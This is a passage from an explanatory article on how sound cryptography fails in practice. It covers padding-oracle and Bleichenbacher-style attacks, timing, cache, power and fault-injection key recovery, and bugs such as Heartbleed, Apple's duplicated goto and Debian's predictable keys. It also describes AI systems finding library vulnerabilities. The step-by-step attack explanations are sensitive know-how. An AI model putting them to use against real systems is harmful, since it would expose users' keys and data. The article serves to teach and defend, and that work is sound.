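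Every implementation that AlFardan and Paterson examined was potentially vulnerable to one of their attacks or an older one, although the attacks did not work against PolarSSL in its default configuration because it sent no error alerts, which violated the standard. Adding random delays was ineffective because an attacker can average them out. AlFardan and Paterson's careful decryption procedure reduced one timing difference from about 2.5 microseconds to 0.32, and a better fix in OpenSSL took around 500 lines of new C code.

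### Patching RSA

After Bleichenbacher's attack, the designers of TLS kept PKCS#1 v1.5 and added a countermeasure. When a server receives a badly formatted secret, it replaces the secret with a random one and continues without reporting an error. The handshake then fails at a later step, with the same alert that any wrong secret would cause.

Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, tested how well this worked in practice. They sent servers one correctly formatted secret and four malformed ones, and compared the reactions. Almost a third of the 100 top-ranked websites, including Facebook and PayPal, were vulnerable, as were products from nine vendors and open-source projects. Earlier evaluations had looked mostly at open-source libraries and found few remaining problems.

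Many of these servers revealed whether a secret was valid through their behavior rather than through a distinct error message. Some reset the connection, let it time out or sent the same alert twice. Under certain configurations, a device made by F5 disconnected at once after a malformed secret but waited for the client's next message after a valid one. The difference showed only if the client stopped sending at that point. With an improved algorithm from 2012, an attacker needs an average of about 10,000 to about 18 million queries, depending on how much the server reveals. Böck and colleagues demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key without having the key.

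*Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) describes Marvin, an attack that relies only on timing. M2Crypto, a library that lets Python programs use OpenSSL, turned a formatting error into a Python exception, which changed the duration of a 155-microsecond call by about 0.6 microseconds. Kario used this difference to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop with 163,000 queries, which took about nine hours.

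Other leaks came from code with no obvious connection to padding. In the library GnuTLS, the likely cause was a logging call. After removing it, Kario found no leak in 34 million connections for each of 31 kinds of test message. In NSS, the library Firefox uses, a fix cut the timing difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. The remaining difference probably came from general-purpose arithmetic code that drops leading zeros from large numbers, so smaller results take less time to process. OpenSSL had the same flaw. Its timing difference was only about 30 nanoseconds, but it was easier to detect than NSS's because OpenSSL's response times varied less.

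As a workaround, Kario proposed that the library return a fake message, computed from the ciphertext and the private key, instead of an error, so that the application has no error to leak. OpenSSL and NSS both adopted this, but many other programs remained exposed. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a running list of affected software, includes Node.js and the Linux kernel, and marks M2Crypto's own fix as ineffective. Red Hat warns that most of the affected applications built on OpenSSL received only workarounds and may still be vulnerable when they use smart cards or hardware security modules. In a 2025 talk at the OpenSSL Conference, Kario described using the same statistical methods to find several more leaking implementations in OpenSSL.

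### Removing the construction

Each of these patches required a server to decrypt attacker-chosen data with a secret key, examine the result and then behave identically whatever it found. A logging call or an exception several layers away in the code could defeat the patch by making the server behave differently.

Authenticated encryption avoids this. In AES-GCM, the tag covers the ciphertext and there is no padding. The receiver can reject an altered message before looking at any decrypted text, so neither the error nor its timing depends on the plaintext. Krawczyk's 2001 paper recommended computing the tag over the ciphertext before Vaudenay published his attack, and Black and Urtubia's *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002) argued for authenticated encryption soon after. Deployment lagged, and in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS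 1.2, the first version of TLS to offer authenticated encryption.

Replacing PKCS#1 v1.5 with OAEP, which has a security proof, would not have ruled out these attacks, because the server must still decrypt a message before it can check it. In 2001 James Manger showed that if an OAEP implementation reveals whether the first decrypted byte is zero, an attacker can decrypt a message with roughly as many queries as the key has bits, or about a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. The slides *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography* show how an implementation can behave differently depending on the result of its checks. They compare the short algorithm from the proof with realistic decryption code, which has an added step that copies the message into memory only if the checks pass. Bleichenbacher's paper had already suggested checking messages before decryption, which is better than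 checking right after it.

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only authenticated encryption and drops RSA key transport, which two decades of patches had failed to make safe. The two sides instead agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server uses its long-term key only to sign, so an attacker has no RSA ciphertext to vary. These changes don't rule out coding mistakes, and AlFardan and Paterson cautioned in 2013 that nobody had closely examined TLS's authenticated ciphers for side channels.

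Removing PKCS#1 v1.5 encryption from TLS 1.3 protects a server only if every system that uses the server's key also drops it. Tibor Jager, Jörg Schwenk and Juraj Somorovsky showed that an attacker can attack TLS 1.3 connections by using Bleichenbacher's method on a vulnerable older server to forge the signatures that TLS 1.3 relies on. POODLE and DROWN also depended on servers that still supported obsolete versions of SSL. Outside TLS, the email standard S/MIME and the web-token format JWT still allowed PKCS#1 v1.5 encryption when Kario wrote in 2023.

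## How do running time, power use and induced faults reveal keys?

A padding oracle reveals messages but usually not the key. Other attackers recover the key by measuring a device while it computes or by making it compute wrongly. Both methods exploit model gaps, because the oracles in a security game answer each query in a single step and never make mistakes. How much each attack matters depends largely on the access it needs. Some attacks work over a network, others require running a program on the victim's machine, and many require physical access to the device.

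### Kocher's timing attack

To decrypt or sign with RSA, a computer raises a number y to a secret exponent x and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The exponent is far too large for the computer to multiply by y over and over, so it uses a method called square-and-multiply. It starts with 1 and goes through the bits of x from left to right. If a bit is 1, it multiplies the result by y. After every bit except the last, it squares the result. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result goes from 1 to y, y², y³, y⁶, y¹² and finally y¹³.

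Each 1 bit in the secret exponent requires an extra multiplication, so the total time roughly indicates how many 1s it contains. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed that an attacker can get the whole exponent. The time for a multiplication varies slightly with the numbers involved, and an attacker who knows the number being raised to that exponent can work out what those numbers were.

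The attacker needs the total times of many operations that use the same x and different known values of y, and must know how the software works. If the exponent has w bits, each total time is

T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t₍w₋₁₎

where tᵢ is the time spent on bit i and e covers measurement error and overhead. The attacker guesses the first b bits, simulates that part of the computation for every y, and subtracts the simulated time from each measured total. The variance of what is left, meaning how widely it scatters, shows whether the guess was right:

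- If all b bits are right, the subtraction removes b sources of variation, and the remaining variance is Var(e) + (w − b)Var(t).
- If only the first c bits are right, the simulation goes astray after bit c. The real times for the other w − c bits are still in the total, and the b − c wrong estimates add unrelated variation of their own. The variance is Var(e) + (w + b − 2c)Var(t). (Kocher's paper prints w − b + 2c, but his next calculation uses the correct form.)

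Suppose the exponent has 128 bits and the attacker knows the first nine. The variance is Var(e) + 118 Var(t) if the attacker guesses the tenth bit correctly and Var(e) + 120 Var(t) if not. The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance and moves on to the next bit, reusing the same measurements. After a mistake, no later guess reduces the variance, so the attacker notices the error and goes back.

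Kocher tested his timing attack on 5,000 timings of RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. Each operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.235 milliseconds. With 250 timings, his formula predicted that a right guess would beat a wrong one 84% of the time at the start of the exponent, where guessing is hardest. He measured a rate of 88.5% over all positions. The experiment tested individual guesses and used very accurate timings, so it didn't show that someone could extract a complete key over a network.

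### Blinding

The obvious defence is to make every operation take the same time, but Kocher thought this would be hard because compilers, caches and processor instructions all introduce variation. Random delays help less than one might expect. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so if 1,000 are enough when the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, raising it to one second increases the number to 10 million. Delays that large also make the user wait several extra seconds for each operation.

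Kocher recommended blinding, which keeps the attacker from knowing the number that the computer raises to the secret power. A toy RSA key with n = 143, public exponent 7 and secret exponent 103 shows how it works. To sign the number 2, the computer does the following:

1. It picks a random number r, say 3, and computes 3⁷ mod 143 = 42.
2. It multiplies 2 by 42 and raises the result, 84, to the secret exponent, which gives 46.
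3. It divides by r. Modulo 143, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 48, since 3 × 48 = 144 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 63, which is also what 2¹⁰³ gives directly.

The secret exponent undoes the public one, so r⁷ becomes r again, which the computer divides out. An attacker who knows the message is 2 doesn't know that the computer worked on 84, so they can't simulate the computation. The computer must use a new r each time.

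Kocher warned that blinding doesn't provably prevent timing attacks. For example, the average time still reveals roughly how many 1s the exponent contains. To hide this number, the computer can add a random multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent, where p and q are the two primes whose product is n. This changes the exponent's bits without changing the result.

### Timing a web server

Many programmers thought servers were safe from timing attacks because other work on the machine would drown out the signal. Servers also compute RSA up to four times faster by doing one exponentiation modulo p and another modulo q, then combining the results using the Chinese remainder theorem. Kocher's original attack fails against this method because an attacker who doesn't know p or q can't simulate the steps.

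*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) described an attack that finds q, a secret prime factor of the RSA modulus. It relied on two optimisations in OpenSSL 0.9.7 that made decryption time change abruptly when the submitted number g passed q. The first, Montgomery multiplication, sometimes needs an extra subtraction. The chance of this is (g mod q)/2R, where R is a fixed power of two, so it rises as g approaches q from below and then drops to almost nothing. The second was a fast multiplication routine that OpenSSL used only for numbers of equal length. Just above q, g mod q is small, so OpenSSL fell back on a slower routine. As g passes q, the first effect makes decryption faster and the second makes it slower, but one is usually clearly stronger.

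The attack is a binary search:

1. The attacker already knows the first few bits of q. They construct g from these bits followed by zeros, and g′ by changing the next bit of g to 1.
2. They time the server's decryption of both numbers.
3. If the times differ a lot, q lies between g and g′, and its next bit is 0. If the times are close, both numbers are below q and the bit is 1.

For a 1,024-bit key, q has 512 bits. Once the attacker has half of them, an algorithm by Don Coppersmith finds the rest. To average out the noise, Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring numbers seven times each for every g and g′. Recovering 256 bits this way took 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. The attack worked against an Apache web server in another building half a mile away, with three routers in between. The server's countermeasure against Bleichenbacher's attack did not stop it,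 because Brumley and Boneh timed the decryption, which happens before the server checks the format.

Small changes to the software had large effects on the attack. Adding six instructions that do nothing reversed the sign of the time difference for one bit of q. Compiling OpenSSL without optimisation cut the number of queries the attack needed to under 359,000. Brumley and Boneh concluded that developers shouldn't assume a program is safe because a timing attack on it has failed, since even a minor patch could bring the leak back.

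OpenSSL already offered blinding, which reduced speed by 2% to 10%, but Apache's encryption module didn't switch it on. The attack stopped working when OpenSSL 0.9.7b made blinding the default. This attack required less access than any other attack on keys discussed so far, since anyone who could connect to the server could send the queries. However, it only worked on networks where timing varied by less than about a millisecond.

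### Sharing a processor with the attacker

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine can learn much more by timing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and is shared by different programs. The attacker's program fills the cache with its own data, lets the victim encrypt something, and then times how long it takes to read its own data back. A slow read means the victim's program has displaced that data, so the attacker learns roughly which memory addresses the victim used. Many AES programs look up values in a table, at a position that depends on a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key. An attacker who knows the message and the position can work out part of the key.

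*CacheBleed*, by Yarom, Genkin and Heninger, describes a timing attack on the RSA code in OpenSSL 1.0.2f. OpenSSL's programmers had designed this code to be constant-time, so that its timing and memory use would not depend on the key. It used the same 64-byte lines of the cache whatever the key was, but the positions it used within each line still depended on the key. On Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, two programs that use the same section of the cache at once delay each other slightly. By measuring these delays over 16,000 operations, Yarom and colleagues recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA keys.

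Customers in cloud data centres routinely share processors with strangers. The research group VUSec rented machines on Google Cloud and showed that an attacker could find and leak other customers' cryptographic data within hours. Their exploit, L1TF Reloaded, combined two flaws that researchers had reported in January 2018. Both involve transient execution, in which a processor executes instructions early, based on a guess, and later discards the results but leaves traces of them in the cache. Software patches for older processors had blocked particular attacks without removing the cause.

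LoongLeak, a flaw in two Loongson processors used mainly in China, can expose data without the attacker having to time anything. Researchers at the German security centre CISPA published it in August 2026. One of the processors' instructions loads 32 bits of data into a 64-bit register and leaves the other 32 bits undefined. Those bits could contain data that other programs or the operating system had left in the cache. With the processors' 256-bit extension, the undefined part grows to 28 bytes. According to Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратный баг, который нельзя починить патчем*, the researchers found the flaw with a tool that ran the same instructions on a real processor and on a software emulator and compared the results.

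A hardware flaw in Loongson processors lets an attacker read secret data from the L1 cache. The attacker needs to run an ordinary program, with no special privileges, on the same processor core as the victim. The program can read the host's data even from inside a virtual machine. The news report *В процессорах Loongson для Linux-систем обнаружили аппаратную утечку данных из L1-кеша* (2026) gives an average speed of 316 megabytes per second in the laboratory, and about 5 or 6 when the attack had to switch between programs or virtual machines. Even the lower speed is very fast for stealing keys, and the researchers recovered a complete 512-bit disk-encryption key from the Linux kernel. Constant-time code offers no protection, because the processor copies the secret data straight into the attacker's registers.

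Software can't repair the flaw in Loongson's processors, but the Russian reports describe a workaround in which the operating system overwrites the cache before returning control to a program. This slowed the researchers' tests by at most 1.4%. The newer processor must also run only one thread per core, which reduces performance considerably more. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) nevertheless describes software mitigations as not feasible. Loongson has fixed the flaw in a new revision of the newer processor.

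### Measuring power and radiation

Smart cards and other small devices often keep their keys in a chip that the owner shouldn't be able to read. An attacker who holds such a device can measure its power use, which changes as the transistors switch. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described two ways to get keys from these measurements.

Simple power analysis needs little more than a graph of the power use, called a trace. In an unprotected RSA operation, squarings and multiplications can look different on the trace, so an attacker can read the exponent from left to right. A squaring followed by another squaring means a 0, and a squaring followed by a multiplication means a 1.

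If the order of operations doesn't depend on the key, the attacker can turn to differential power analysis. A chip uses a slightly different amount of power when it handles a 1 than when it handles a 0. The difference is far too small to see in one trace, but it shows up in averages. Against AES the attack works like this:

1. The attacker records traces while the device encrypts many known messages, often thousands of them.
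2. They guess one byte of the key. For each message, they combine the guess with the corresponding message byte, apply the first substitution step of AES and note one bit of the result.
3. They sort the traces into two groups, according to whether this predicted bit is 0 or 1, average each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. If the guess is right, the difference shows a spike at the moment when the chip handled that bit. If it is wrong, the groups are nearly random and the difference stays close to zero.

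As with a padding oracle, the attacker can work one byte at a time, trying all 256 values for each. Averaging over four times as many traces halves the noise, so noise mainly slows the attacker down.

*Power Analysis Attacks 101*, a set of slides by Brkić, presents a later refinement that predicts how many 1s a whole byte contains and checks how well this correlates with the power use. The slides also show how much an attacker with physical access can change. Working with a small development board, Brkić controlled its clock, increased the resistance across which he measured the current, and removed the capacitors that smooth the power supply.

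Unprotected AES hardware still leaks in 2026. Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, tested AES-256 on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. He recorded 20,000 traces of power use or electromagnetic emissions per configuration and compared those for a fixed input with those for random inputs. At each point in time, the test divides the difference between the two averages by the difference that noise would typically produce. A result, called t, above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. Noise alone would produce such a value at a given point only about once in 150,000 times. Waszkiewicz found 84 such points in the power measurements and 10 in the electromagnetic ones. The chip therefore fails the standard for side-channel resistance, but the test doesn't extract a key or show how much work that would take.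 Waszkiewicz also used a laboratory board built for such measurements.

EUCLEAK is more worrying, because it affected a certified product that many people rely on. In September 2024 the security company NinjaLab showed how to extract the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Its Infineon security chip signs with ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret nonce k for each signature. Part of the signature is

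s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

where x is the private key and h is the hash of the message. The attacker knows h, r, s and q, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for x.

Infineon's code computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time depends on its input. To hide the nonce k, the programmers first multiplied it by a random 32-bit number. Roche's *EUCLEAK* explains that the timing, which an attacker could measure from the chip's electromagnetic radiation, leaked enough to recover this blinded nonce. The attacker could then find k by trying all of the blinding factor's possible values, of which there are only about 4.3 billion. Blinding stopped Brumley and Boneh because their attack depended on choosing the input, which this attack did not require.

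The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The attacker needs only a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements, but must get hold of the token and, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), use expensive equipment. EUCLEAK therefore mainly threatens people whom a well-funded attacker has singled out. For them it is serious because the stolen key would let an attacker clone the token, as Kondziela (2025) points out in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable, but owners can't update the firmware on older ones.

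### Causing errors on purpose

In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single incorrect signature can reveal an RSA key. Their attack exploits a speed-up in which the device computes the signature modulo p and modulo q separately, the same speed-up that made Kocher's original attack fail.

Take the toy key again, with p = 11, q = 13 and public exponent 7. The correct signature on the message 2 is 63, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11 and 11 when divided by 13. Suppose a fault disturbs only the second half of the computation, so that the device gets 5 instead of 11. It combines 8 and 5 into the faulty signature 96. The attacker then does the following:

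1. They apply the public exponent: 96⁷ mod 143 = 112. A correct signature would have given 2.
2. They subtract the message: 112 − 2 = 110. This is a multiple of 11, because the half of the computation modulo 11 was right, but not of 13.
3. They compute the greatest common divisor of 110 and 143, which is 11. This is p, and dividing 143 by 11 gives q.

Computing a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, so the attacker factors n without solving the hard problem behind RSA. The original attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one, but Arjen Lenstra pointed out that the faulty signature and the message are enough. The attacker must know the exact number that the device signed, including any padding, but doesn't have to cause the fault. A server with failing hardware could leak its key to anyone who collects its signatures.

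A device can protect itself by checking each result with the public exponent before releasing it. OpenSSL already did this when Brumley and Boneh studied it. They wrote a patch that made the check faster and found that this alone changed the size of the timing leak they were exploiting.

Faults also break AES. An attacker who encrypts the same message twice, once normally and once with a fault near the end, can compare the two ciphertexts and rule out most values for parts of the key. A common way to cause the fault is a voltage glitch, a very short drop in the chip's power supply. The drop slows signals inside the chip, so the next clock tick captures a wrong value. The attacker has to find a combination of voltage, starting time and duration that works, because a glitch that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong resets the chip.

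Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *GlitchLab*. Their software sorts the chip's reactions into five kinds, such as a normal run, a crash or an error of the wrong type. It uses them to choose the next glitch, so the search can improve even before the first success. They tried two search strategies on AES, a program loop and a password check, and both found a useful fault every time. On AES and the loop, the strategies needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than established methods. On the password check, the established methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* that a usable AES fault took 2.7 to 5.2 seconds and getting the chip to accept a wrong password took 34 to 142 seconds.

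These times start once the equipment is connected and working. The attacker must have the circuit board, reach the processor's power supply, and be able to restart the chip and repeat the operation at will. Hossain and colleagues used three copies of Riscure's Pinata, which is made for practising such attacks, and their study did not cover finding a way to inject the glitch. On an unfamiliar product, that preparation could take far longer than the search.

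## What bugs in surrounding code defeated sound cryptography?

A programming mistake affects every copy of a program, and an attacker may be able to exploit it from anywhere on the internet, whereas glitching a chip disturbs one device at a time. Three well-known mistakes, each involving one or two lines of code, were implementation gaps, in which the code departs from the proved scheme.

### Heartbleed

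In 2012 OpenSSL added support for TLS "heartbeat" messages, which let one side of a connection check that the other is still there. The sender transmits some data and a two-byte field giving its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the length field specified without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send one byte and declare 65,535, and the server would return that byte along with almost 64 KB of whatever lay next to it in memory. The attacker could repeat this indefinitely, and servers normally kept no record of it. The standard required receivers to discard messages whose declared length was too large, and the fix, released in April 2014, added the missing check.

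*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) says that up to 66% of websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed. That is probably too high, because 66% is the combined market share of the two web servers that usually relied on OpenSSL, and many sites using them ran unaffected versions of OpenSSL. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS sites were initially vulnerable.

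Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that runs servers for other websites, tried to extract a private key from the leaked memory and failed, and they suspected it might be impossible. On 11 April 2014 they put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try. Fedor Indutny, a software developer, recovered the key the same day after at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila, of Finland's national cybersecurity centre, needed about 100,000. Cloudflare had restarted the server that day, which may have made the key easier to find, but others soon succeeded too.

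An attacker can easily recognise an RSA key in the leaked memory. For a 2,048-bit key, each of the two secret prime factors of n takes up 128 bytes. The attacker treats every 128-byte stretch of the memory as a number and checks whether it divides n. If one does, the attacker can compute the private key from it.

The proofs about TLS's encryption remained true despite Heartbleed, but they assume the attacker doesn't have the server's secrets, and the bug let attackers read those secrets from the server's memory. Factoring the RSA modulus from scratch was as hard as ever, and if the attacker had completed a normal handshake, the server even encrypted the stolen memory correctly. Installing the fix didn't make a stolen key safe again. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites they knew to be vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same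 private key.

### Apple's duplicated line

When a browser connects to a website, the site sends a certificate containing its long-term public key. In the most common kinds of handshake, it also sends a fresh Diffie-Hellman value, signed with the matching private key. The signature shows that the value came from the site and not from someone in between. Apple's code for checking it contained these lines, slightly simplified:

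```
if ((err = update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;
err = sslRawVerify(...);
```

The code hashes the signed data step by step and jumps to the label "fail" if a step goes wrong. In C, an "if" without braces controls only the next statement, so the second "goto fail" always runs, despite its indentation, and skips the last line, which checks the signature. Because every earlier step succeeded, err is still 0, and the function returns 0, the value that signals a valid signature.

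Someone controlling the network could therefore pass on the real site's certificate, substitute their own Diffie-Hellman value and attach any signature. TLS 1.2 checked the signature with a different function, but an attacker posing as the server could choose an older version of TLS that used the faulty one. iPhones had the bug from September 2012 until February 2014.

A proof for a signature scheme shows that anyone without the private key would have to solve the underlying hard problem to produce a new signature that passes verification. That remained true of the signatures Apple relied on, but it didn't help because the attacker never had to pass verification.

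### Debian's predictable keys

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, was investigating warnings from a debugging tool that OpenSSL was reading memory nobody had set. The warnings pointed to a line that appeared in two places in the random-number generator:

```
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

This line appeared in two places, and in each it mixed the contents of a buffer into the generator's internal state. Removing it was harmless in one place, where the buffer might hold leftover memory, but in the other the buffer held the unpredictable data that seeded the generator. The maintainer asked about removing the line on OpenSSL's developer mailing list, got an encouraging reply and removed both copies.

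After that, almost the only thing that varied from one run to the next was the process ID, the number Linux gives to each running program. Linux had 32,768 possible process IDs by default, so Debian and its offshoot Ubuntu could generate only about that many different keys for each combination of key type, length and processor type. Luciano Bello discovered this in May 2008, and the security researcher HD Moore then generated every 2,048-bit RSA key for ordinary PCs, and the 1,024-bit DSA keys, in about two hours. Signing with a sound DSA key on an affected machine might also have exposed that key, because DSA, like ECDSA, needs a secret nonce for each signature, and the bug made nonces easier to guess.

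Every proof built on the guessing game assumes a randomly chosen key. The theorems stayed true but didn't apply to keys from a list of 32,768. Ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem because each key encrypted and signed correctly.

### How common are such bugs?

Blessing, Specter and Weitzner studied 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight open-source cryptographic libraries, which other programs use for encryption and signatures. All eight libraries are written mainly in C or C++, and OpenSSL accounted for 153 of the vulnerabilities. Using the categories of the US National Vulnerability Database, the researchers attributed 37.2% to memory errors, such as Heartbleed, and 27.2% to cryptographic errors. Most of the rest were problems such as poor input checking or numerical mistakes. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, the cryptographic share was between 3.6% and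 11.1%, depending on the scoring system.

The category behind the 27.2% includes insufficient randomness, which would cover a bug like Debian's, so even that figure doesn't measure how often the mathematics failed.

*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), the published version of the study, found that memory problems caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries. Across all libraries, it attributed 27.5% of vulnerabilities to cryptographic design and implementation, and a further 19.4% to side channels. The higher figure for memory doesn't necessarily mean such errors became more common, since it also counts bugs that memory problems only made worse.

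The 2021 version also estimated that, in the three libraries with usable records, a median of 4.18 years passed between the release that introduced a bug and the release that fixed it. OpenSSL gained roughly one known vulnerability for every thousand lines of code added. Both figures are lower bounds because they include only bugs that have been found.

### Twelve flaws in one release

An AI system run by the security firm AISLE found all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed on 27 January 2026. AISLE sells this system, so the company's description of the results needs checking. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, that one was older than OpenSSL itself, and that its system proposed five of the patches OpenSSL accepted.

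In its advisory, OpenSSL (2026) confirms the main numbers. It credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve reports, though someone else independently reported one flaw a month later. It also credits them with developing five fixes, one jointly with an OpenSSL developer. OpenSSL doesn't say when each bug first appeared, but exactly three affect every version it examined, which fits AISLE's account.

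AISLE's account makes the flaws sound more severe than the full list does. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws High, one Moderate and ten Low. Seven were in code that reads files and messages in standard formats, and most could do no more than crash a program.

A High-severity flaw in OpenSSL resembled Heartbleed, but it let an attacker write to memory instead of reading it. CMS, a format for encrypted email and other messages, can carry data encrypted with AES-GCM, along with the nonce needed to decrypt it. OpenSSL copied the nonce into a fixed amount of space without checking that it would fit. A nonce that was too long could crash the program or possibly let the attacker run their own code. AES-GCM provably detects altered messages by checking an authentication tag, but the overflow happened before that check, so the attacker didn't need a key.

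Two of the Low-severity flaws left some data unprotected. CVE-2025-69418 was in OpenSSL's hardware-accelerated code for OCB, an authenticated-encryption mode that Rogaway and colleagues had designed and proved secure. OCB works on 16-byte blocks. Given a 20-byte message, the code encrypted the first 16 bytes but did not move its position forward, so it then processed the first four bytes again instead of the last four. Those last four bytes could be sent unencrypted, and the authentication tag didn't cover them, so an attacker could read or change them without detection.

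The proof for OCB remained true but didn't apply to this code, which didn't compute OCB. The Low rating was reasonable because TLS doesn't use OCB, and OpenSSL's usual interface avoids the bug by handling the leftover bytes in a separate call. The other flaw was in a command-line tool that, with certain signature algorithms, signed only the first 16 MB of a file and reported success.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

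In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in widely used cryptographic libraries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs in implementations of protocols and algorithms including TLS, AES-GCM and SSH. The bugs let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, for example. Anthropic has since found flaws in algorithms too, but it attributes the earlier weaknesses to programmers' mistakes.

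One bug was in Botan, a C++ library, and had the same effect as Apple's duplicated line. A browser or other client trusts a fixed set of "root" certificates and accepts a website's certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. As Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* explains, Botan's certificate_known function was supposed to check whether a certificate was in the trusted set, but it only looked for a trusted certificate with the same name and, if present, the same key identifier, both of which anyone can copy. An attacker could therefore make a certificate for any website, give it the name of a trusted root and sign it with their own key. Botan, unlike OpenSSL, accepted the forged certificate as a root and then verified the attacker's signature with the attacker's own public key.

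Anthropic's public list of disclosed flaws (2026) includes several more bugs of this kind. In wolfSSL, a library for small devices, one decryption function didn't check the tag on ChaCha20-Poly1305 messages. Another function accepted a signature of two zeros as valid for any message. Of the 12 wolfSSL findings with public vulnerability numbers, seven were errors in cryptographic procedures or checks and five were memory errors. Automated testing has traditionally fed a program random input until it crashes. Carlini and colleagues point out that this method is poor at finding logic errors, because a program that accepts a forged signature keeps running normally.

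### Is the stock of bugs shrinking?

Every fix removes a bug, but OpenSSL's vulnerability counts are not yet evidence that few are left. stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, an independent tracker, lists 68 vulnerabilities for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 18 in 2025 and 13 in 2024. AISLE counts 14 for 2025, so the totals depend on the method, but the increase is far larger than that difference. The increase reflects more searching, and perhaps more willingness to assign numbers to minor bugs, not a sudden decline in code quality.

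When several teams search for bugs independently, the overlap in what they find gives a rough idea of how many remain. If they keep finding the same bugs, there are probably few others of that kind. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that AISLE found five of the seven flaws in OpenSSL's April 2026 release, and that other researchers independently reported three of those five. One of the three was a memory error that Anthropic reported 63 days after AISLE. Fort, who wrote the article and works at AISLE, credits the fix to his company, while OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also names Anthropic's researcher. This overlap is encouraging, but the teams may have found the same bugs because they used similar tools on the same parts of the code.

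Other evidence suggests that a single search misses many bugs, even close to one it has found. Two weeks after the January release, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the High-severity flaw also affected a second type of CMS message, and OpenSSL widened its advisory. In September 2025 AISLE had found a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on one type of processor. A year later OpenSSL disclosed another timing leak in SM2 signing, this time on all platforms. In November 2026 it disclosed a bug in AES-GCM-SIV, another authenticated-encryption mode, in which an empty piece of header data caused the code to discard the earlier pieces, leaving them unprotected by the tag.

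Programmers also keep adding bugs. A change in version 3.11.0 introduced the Botan flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), and version 3.11.1 fixed it. In September 2026, OpenSSL fixed a memory error that existed only in its new 4.0 series. Easier bug discovery can help if developers search new code before they release it. Fort reports that OpenSSL's maintainers already use AISLE's system this way and that it stopped several vulnerabilities from shipping in 2025. Memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs about code could go further by ruling out whole classes of bugs.

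Finding a bug is also only the first step. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The patch count may be hard to confirm. When the security company VulnCheck checked an earlier version of Anthropic's list, the headline figure was 421 patches, but the individual entries showed only 202. After a patch is released, users still have to install it, while attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

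So far, easier bug-finding has mainly shown how many bugs were already there. If that number is now shrinking, reports of bugs in old, unchanged code should become rarer even as searching gets easier. OpenSSL's record for 2026 doesn't show that yet.

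## Why do developers misuse sound primitives?

A program can be insecure even if the cryptographic library it calls has no bugs. An algorithm's security proof holds only under certain conditions, and the programmer calling the library has to meet some of them, such as hashing a message before signing it and never using a nonce twice. The programmer may never see these conditions. The nonce rule, for example, is stated in a theorem and mentioned somewhere in the standard, but the library just has a parameter called "iv" that accepts any bytes of the right length. If the programmer passes in the same bytes every time, the output still looks random and the other side can still decrypt it, so ordinary tests pass.

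### One repeated nonce in ECDSA

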